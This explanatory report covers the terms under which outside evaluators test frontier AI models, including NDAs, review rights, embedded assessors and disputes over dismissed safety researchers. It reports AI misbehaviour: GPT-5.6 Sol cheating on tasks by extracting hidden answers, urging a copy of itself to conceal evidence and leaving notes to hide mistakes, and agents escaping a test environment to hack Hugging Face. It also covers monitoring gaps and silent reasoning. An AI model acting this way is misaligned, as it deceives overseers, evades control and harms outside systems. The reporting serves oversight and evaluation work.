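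| Training on the test | A written ban, backed by questions the lab never sees | A spoken promise, or no mention | The model does much better on questions the lab has seen than on similar new ones |

### What the NDA covers

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers in November 2025. Under these excerpts, testers must keep confidential every non-public model, its outputs, and anything they create or discover by using it. One excerpt makes the terms of the contract confidential too. Another ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The excerpts seem to come from more than one contract, so a particular tester may not have agreed to all of these terms.

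Under the contract, each version of a model stays non-public until OpenAI releases that version. If a tester finds a problem in an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards, and OpenAI never releases that version, the tester still needs permission to publish the finding after the model launches. The contract is therefore most restrictive where the results may be most alarming. Repeating the important tests on the public version helps, because one of the excerpts exempts those results from secrecy.

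A tester who can't get a narrower NDA should at least ask for the right to say that the test took place, how long it lasted and whether the lab had to approve the report. If the terms are secret, readers may never learn that the lab had a veto.

### Fact-checking, approval and redaction

Labs have a good reason to read a report before it is published, since a tester may unknowingly reveal a trade secret or describe the system wrongly. If the lab only checks facts, the tester can reject its corrections, but a lab that has to approve the text can hold up the whole report over one disputed sentence.

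OpenAI's policy is to "review and approve" testers' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is riskier for the tester, because a company could describe an interpretation it dislikes as an error. OpenAI names reports that METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular published after such a review. These reports show that OpenAI lets testers publish, but they don't show what it asked them to change or whether it blocked anything else.

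SecureBio sends a developer its report in advance so that the developer can identify confidential business information, but does not let the developer remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause biological harm. When it redacts anything, it says whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

That statement reveals none of the lab's secrets, and readers learn a good deal from it. Readers of METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic knew they were missing most of the strongest evidence because METR was free to say so. Under Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, openness is also the default, and evaluators should disclose enough for readers to assess the quality and limits of the work.

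Redaction clauses don't help if the tester never received the information. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, covered in the next section, let OpenAI withhold some information from Apollo.

### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR was unusually open about the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, published on 26 June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and a set-up guide for Codex, its coding tool. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR tested the model under a standard NDA. Because METR had received sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post.

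METR disclosed OpenAI's review in a note on independence before the summary and explained it in a footnote. The two had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential material and intellectual property, and would not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR said it had not changed any conclusion, or the tone, because of the review. It could freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

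This right mattered to METR's main conclusion. METR had tried to measure how long a software task can be, in human working time, before GPT-5.6 Sol fails half the time. The model kept cheating, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores were not public, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on them that was less favourable to OpenAI.

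OpenAI approved some embarrassing findings. METR reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It also described incidents from inside OpenAI, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. This is reasonable evidence that the reviewers kept to the informal understanding, at least in this case.

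A sceptic might still find METR's interpretation generous. METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared this behaviour, because OpenAI would then probably notice worse behaviour too. The argument has some force, but it is better evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works than that the model is safe, and METR said that later models might learn to avoid detection. Readers can't tell whether METR would have written the same about a company whose cooperation it didn't need.

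METR understood the review as a check for confidential information, while OpenAI's general policy also includes a check for factual accuracy, and a communications team usually considers the company's reputation too. A tester in the same position should ask for the informal understanding in writing. It could be one sentence saying that the lab may remove only confidential information and that the tester may publish if the lab has not objected within, say, ten working days.

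### Who pays

OpenAI says that its payments to outside testers never depend on the result. Some testers, including METR, decline payment. METR does accept free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. OpenAI's policy lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation, so by that definition METR is compensated by the companies whose models it tests.

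SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, refuses money from others, and discloses in each public report whether it was paid. A fixed, disclosed fee is easier to deal with than the hope of another contract, because the tester gets the same amount whether the news is good or bad. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many testing organisations are small, which makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the developers they assess.

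### FrontierMath and the ownership of a test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, announced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a model the public could not use until the following April, and claimed that it had solved about 25% of the problems. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support, which no earlier version had mentioned.

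According to a January 2025 forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed NDAs and, to avoid leaks, were not to discuss the problems by email or use online editors. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. The press soon covered the story, for example Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

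Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI, which had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of questions kept back for checking. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. Epoch had asked for this before the November announcement, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before it announced o3.

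Epoch told some contributors, but not all, that an AI lab was funding the project, and it did not name the lab. Its contract barred it from identifying OpenAI, but would have allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. In a reply to the forum post, Epoch called its lack of openness a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder.

The same reply disclosed that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Several readers urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor doubted that it would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check, and companies sometimes train on test material without noticing. Another reader answered that breaking a written contract would at least carry a greater legal risk if an employee later exposed the breach.

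A promise not to train on the problems also leaves a company free to use them to guide development. It can test dozens of experimental models on them and continue with whichever scores best. Some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known this, because they expected to help warn people about AI progress and did not want to speed it up. Other readers thought OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems, and that informing the public was worth speeding up progress slightly.

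Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's 25% score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The holdout set for that test was still in development, although Epoch's reply on the forum had described it as already existing. Epoch planned a set of 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large effect. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. On 50 new problems of equal difficulty, it could easily score anywhere between about 12% and 38% by chance. A gain of five percentage points from having seen the other problems would probably go unnoticed.

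Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. It kept working with OpenAI, which had commissioned a further, even harder set of problems. A notice about OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the test now accompanies the scores, including those in Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists donors and amounts, including a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, for improving FrontierMath. These changes let readers take the conflict of interest into account, but OpenAI still owns the original problems under its contract.

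Testers who own all their questions may still reveal them to the lab by running the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that prompts sent through a lab's API reach the lab as readable text. A contract can require the lab not to store these prompts, and OpenAI says it offers this where needed. SecureBio bans companies from training on its tests, keeps a private holdout set and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't target particular questions.

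A technical solution also exists, but it is still experimental. In August 2026 MINT Research described a "double-blind" test of Google's Gemini, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute used prompts that Google could not see, while the model stayed hidden from the testers. The set-up still required some trust in Google, so it is only a partial solution.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

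In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, describes itself in *Governance* as the Forum's founder and chair. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND among the other founding members, and adds that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions.

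SecureBio helped to write the standard and has published how it applies the minimum conditions:

- **Access:** The tester tries a version close to the product, asks for one without safeguards, and says so publicly if the access was too limited to support a judgement.
- **Conflicts of interest:** The developer has no organisational or financial control over the tester, no payment depends on the findings, and the tester discloses its funding and other conflicts.
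- **Autonomy:** The tester chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and text.
- **Openness:** The report gives the tests, settings, results, model versions and dates of access.
- **Sensitive information:** The tester may withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but the developer may not use redaction to hide bad results.

METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol do not clearly meet the condition on autonomy. METR controlled the text in practice, but OpenAI could legally have blocked some of METR's conclusions.

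The standard is voluntary, and much of it works through disclosure. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio received four of the five business days OpenAI had agreed to for its Astra model, and that SecureBio's checklist compares this with the standard's 20. The standard did not get SecureBio more time, but it let readers see the shortfall.

In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about testers who work inside labs. It asks labs to narrow their NDAs, set a time limit on redaction, and redact only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security. It also asks them not to retaliate, for example by suing, against testers who reach unflattering conclusions.

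Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses obvious conflicts of interest. The checklist covers evaluators' employment by the developer or a direct competitor only at the time of the test, so it omits a job that ended last month or an offer for next month. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. One evaluator in METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, which went further than the checklist requires.

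Bak-Coleman also points out that the standard forbids control by the developer but not by one of its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, in 2025. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose that stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not disqualify Goodfire. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The objection to the standard's wording is fair, and adding a question about the past few years would easily fix the larger gap.

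### Does the need for access soften the findings?

Payment terms can't remove a tester's wish to be invited back. Someone who specialises in unreleased models needs the labs' permission to work, and might soften a report without being asked. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

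In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledges that working with non-public models, and getting free use of products, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Some METR staff also have close friends or relations at the labs, and METR shares a research centre with some lab employees. METR lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which it did in partnership with the developer. It evaluated the other three, Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without the developer's involvement.

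*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who fears extinction from AI, goes further and argues that the whole project of outside testing has ended up helping the companies.

Evaluators answer that they control their own methods and disclose their conflicts of interest, and that some closeness is unavoidable. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on safety in the nuclear industry and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. METR also defends imperfect arrangements as a way to try out third-party testing before anyone sets up formal oversight. This is a good reason to run such tests, but METR does not claim that the public can rely on them as a safeguard.

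Testers that publicly criticise developers evidently don't always lose access. METR complained about its short test of o3 in April 2025, and OpenAI gave it more information for GPT-5 four months later. METR reported the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI chose it as an assessor again in November. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI later chose Apollo as an assessor too.

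These cases are weak evidence of how often testers soften their findings, because they come from published reports, and readers can't see what a cautious tester left out. Labs may also avoid inviting the harshest testers. A better check would be to have two teams, one that hopes for future access and one that doesn't need it, run the same tests on the same checkpoint, and then compare their conclusions. Repeating the tests after release is a weaker substitute, because the product may differ from the version the first team used.

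Kokotajlo's remedy is a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. A tester would then depend less on staying on good terms with the lab, provided that the lab could not choose a more agreeable tester instead.

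## Working inside the lab as an embedded assessor

An embedded assessor works temporarily with a lab's internal systems and staff, usually in its offices and on its computers. A remote tester works with whatever the lab sends, such as the early checkpoints and selected internal test results that OpenAI gave outside teams for GPT-5. During 2026, labs went from hosting assessors for a few days or weeks to signing agreements that lasted months. The terms varied widely, and OpenAI's fell short of what its chief executive had promised.

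### What embedding adds

If a model passes a test of whether it lets people switch it off, a remote tester can report the result but can't tell whether the lab trained the model to do well on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, said only someone with access to the lab's internal data could find out, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Logs of the lab's own tests can also show when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

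An assessor with access to a lab's code can read how its monitoring works and look for gaps that would let a misbehaving AI agent go undetected. A remote tester has to guess where those gaps might be.

Embedded assessors can also learn things that they couldn't learn by running a model, including what its builders know but never wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can follow its decisions about building and deploying models, and check that it keeps its safety commitments.

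Embedding also lets assessors start much earlier than the usual few weeks before a launch and look for problems during training and internal use.

One of the first embedded assessors was a METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic earlier in 2026, attacking part of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its agents. METR reports that the employee found several new vulnerabilities.

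### Six days after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits.

Mother Jones reports that the three assessors were first given two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days. There was far too much material to read in that time, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

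The result was therefore incomplete, as Mother Jones points out. But a remote tester could not have done even this much, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

Other researchers published *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face*, which lists experiments they would run if they had unrestricted access to OpenAI. In one, they would tell the model that OpenAI's researchers were watching it closely, then repeat the exercise. If the model attacked less often, it probably knew that OpenAI would disapprove. They would need the original model and test environment as well as the records, and enough time to run the experiment repeatedly.

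### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research also tried a longer arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal system for monitoring its agents. According to the broadcaster CNA, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. Someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

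The researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI later said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. An agreement for a similar exercise should include a return visit to test the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had redacted. METR had negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* in the spring. Those terms let METR state in the report that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that readers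 of the October summary do not have.

Some of this secrecy was reasonable, because a detailed public account of holes in a monitoring system could help an attacker or a future model that learned from it. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* adds that the pilot was not meant to give the public a full picture of the system. But a lab can withhold the details of a vulnerability and still let assessors say that it has removed material. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

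### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment that day. Constantin reports that evaluators would get desks, badges and laptops, and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, OpenAI said only that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work.

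On 18 September, Anthropic named its first partner: Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent evaluator. It was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic is paying for its evaluation work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on the day of the announcement saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem, saying that the money for evaluations should eventually come from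 pooled or government sources.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it and pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is much less than Altman had promised, because a company could hire an auditor who never enters the building and still say it had kept its word.

### METR's team at Anthropic

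Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. Its six members have office space, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

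METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions in a few narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are a large improvement on those of the summer pilot at OpenAI.

METR apparently had to bargain for such terms. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Other testers could publish their minimum terms too, since a lab may find it harder to refuse a reasonable request made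 in public.

For Anthropic's other assessors, the right to publish depends on their tier. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier can publish without it and challenge redactions, as METR can. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, uses the same comparison to argue that METR's team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get teams of examiners, and that METR's six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with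 Anthropic's documents. Krell offers no evidence from inside an AI lab, but the Hugging Face investigators had this problem.

The comparison is also weak because Anthropic picked METR, and banks don't pick their regulators. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address the personal ties.

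### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro reports that assessors can get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. No group automatically gets all of this.

METR plans two assessments. In the first, it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that the company's own tests missed. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) METR can choose what to investigate within that run and will see checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. In the second, it will test whether OpenAI's monitoring detects such behaviour, but the two sides had not settled its scope when OpenAI made the announcement.

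OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first assessment would be less extensive than one METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR said assessors would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Transluce will examine whether the safety tests that OpenAI runs after a model's main training are good enough. It also plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results when deciding whether to release a model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). This second stage may be more valuable, because outsiders rarely learn whether a bad test result changed a launch. OpenAI must approve the models, documents and researchers that Transluce can consult.

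Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. It will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

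### Apollo's terms

Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total if they all work full time. Apollo did not give a start date.

The team will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the rules and safeguards that keep it, or its successors, under human control. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left notes advising later versions to hide mistakes from users. Apollo will assess four claims:

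- OpenAI's training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

Apollo will publish one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

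For the first report, Apollo can run selected public and unreleased models, including checkpoints from the middle of training. It can also examine relevant code and training data, transcripts of the model's reasoning with the rewards it received, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged. This access covers only the models and periods that the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be too technically difficult, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

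OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from Apollo's publications, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. The redactions can include the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers may get the conclusion without the evidence. Apollo can tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions and their ability to check them.

Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. It can suggest names, but OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone not on the list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Infobae adds that follow-up questions about confidential matters must go through OpenAI.

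Apollo can publish something an employee said in these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that part of the monitoring was switched off for a week during a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If it can't see those logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI can refuse, but Apollo can then tell readers about the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

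There is a good argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a careless remark should not become a published fact. But OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked, and because the list of approved contacts is short, managers could probably work out who. Engineers who realise this may say less. Assessors elsewhere who have to accept a similar rule should insist on the right to disclose a refusal, as Apollo can, because otherwise the lab could suppress an awkward fact by staying silent.

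The table compares Apollo's terms with those of METR's team at Anthropic and the summer pilot.

| | Summer pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Time | Three weeks | Began by 15 October | Four months |
| Scope | The internal monitoring system | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Contact with staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI |
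| Public result | A broad summary | METR's own assessments | Two reports |
| Openness about redactions | No independent disclosure | METR can dispute them publicly | Apollo can explain their effect |

### Is this employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers thought OpenAI's agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Von Arx objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them could read staff messages on the company's internal Slack. Colleagues often discuss a problem in messages long before anyone writes a report about it, if anyone ever does, so assessors who can't read those messages have to know what to ask for.

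Tomek Korbak made a similar complaint. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators and was one of three safety employees the company dismissed in October (see the next section). He wrote that auditors need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

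Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that there were no standards for embedded assessments yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally.

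There were no settled standards, as Anthropic had also said in September, but that does not explain why OpenAI chose narrower terms. By November, OpenAI could have started from METR's proposal or the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, and Anthropic had already given METR much broader terms.

The narrow scope may make Apollo's reports more thorough, because six people have a better chance of answering four questions in four months than of auditing a whole company. But Apollo has less freedom than METR to choose what it examines, because it has to stay within the agreed claims, models and periods. METR can follow its own leads within the training run it is examining without needing a new agreement. In October, Apollo Research had argued that embedded evaluators need deep and persistent access. It described the pilot as an ambitious first step.

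OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's more demanding pledge and took this as a sign that OpenAI was backing away from it. He still welcomed the agreements, because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them and the four groups were credible. Both judgements seem fair. The agreements give outsiders more access than they had a year earlier, when most received a checkpoint for a few weeks, but Apollo works under restrictions that no OpenAI employee faces.

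### Could assessors carry secrets to rivals?

Labs fear that testers will carry know-how to a competitor, especially when the testers work inside the company. In the autumn of 2026, for example, METR had a team at Anthropic and was preparing to assess OpenAI's largest training run. Labs already face this risk when employees change jobs, but an assessor may work with several labs in the same year.

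Anthropic deals with the risk partly by isolating the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team has signed binding agreements and works apart from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic, but the six evaluators can't show a puzzling result to their most experienced colleagues, or easily compare it with something METR has seen at another lab.

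Anthropic also withholds details of its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other companies. It says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when they matter to an assessment. They mattered, for example, when METR assessed in the spring whether models could reason at length without writing it down. If a lab changed its architecture so that a model could reason silently, an assessor who read only the chain of thought could miss the most important part of its reasoning. An assessor who can't see the architecture should at least ask the lab to state in writing whether the model can do this, and publish the answer or the refusal.

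## When relations between staff and testers break down

Testers learn much of what they know about an unreleased model from employees who answer their questions. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked with outside testers that summer. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information, but they said the company's reasons were a pretext.

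### What the three researchers did at OpenAI

Staff who deal with testers have often been testers themselves. Balesni helped found Apollo Research in 2023, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025.

All three wanted models to keep writing out their reasoning so that people could monitor it. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing less down. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes how this debate spread between companies. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted an agreement under which companies would not build such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief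 scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. He then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak was meanwhile arguing inside OpenAI that METR would get too little access for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of safety research, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak part of the team working with METR. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

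### From a leak inquiry to three dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating who had leaked the story.

Security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

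Each of them reports hearing a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email.

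On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny that they were the source of the leak and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article damaged their own attempt to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies giving confidential information to The Information.

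The letter also gives Wang's explanation of the emails. An executive had given her access to an inbox so that she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked for it to be removed, but the IT department left it in place and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations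 went beyond their work with an outside testing group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

### What is established and what is not

The two sides disagree about most of what happened, but they agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that Korbak worked with METR as part of his job, and that some of the conversations took place on Signal.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | The researchers' answer | What the public evidence shows |
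|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle secrets? | Yes, more than once | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | OpenAI did not say what the information was |
| Was the contact with outsiders allowed? | OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal | It was part of their work, and Balesni had permission | Neither side has published the policy or the permission |
| Did Wang misuse an inbox? | The access itself was not the problem | She opened one email by accident and reported it | OpenAI did not explain what the problem was |
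| Was safety advocacy the real reason? | No | Yes, or at least part of it | Circumstantial evidence points both ways |

Some of that circumstantial evidence supports OpenAI. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development, but so had hundreds of her colleagues, and nothing suggests that OpenAI dismissed the rest. If OpenAI dismissed people for criticism alone, it would have had many others to dismiss.

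Other evidence makes OpenAI's account harder to accept. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, finds the reasons weak and probably a pretext, partly because different people were given different reasons in simultaneous meetings. The differences prove little by themselves, since one investigation can uncover several unrelated violations. By the researchers' account, OpenAI also put nothing in writing and then referred publicly to a larger breach that it would not describe, which is more troubling because people can't defend themselves against an accusation they haven't heard. The researchers had also heard a rumour about a memo to the board, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised it with them.

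Balesni seemed unsure about the motive. He wrote that part of him wished it had been just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. A frightened company looking for a leak could have treated ordinary contact with testers as suspicious without intending to punish anyone for their opinions. The public evidence doesn't settle whether that happened.

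The disappearing messages made the dispute harder to resolve. Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice", and they protect a conversation if somebody steals a phone. But they also meant that OpenAI could not check what its employees had told Greenblatt, and the employees could not prove that they had told him nothing secret.

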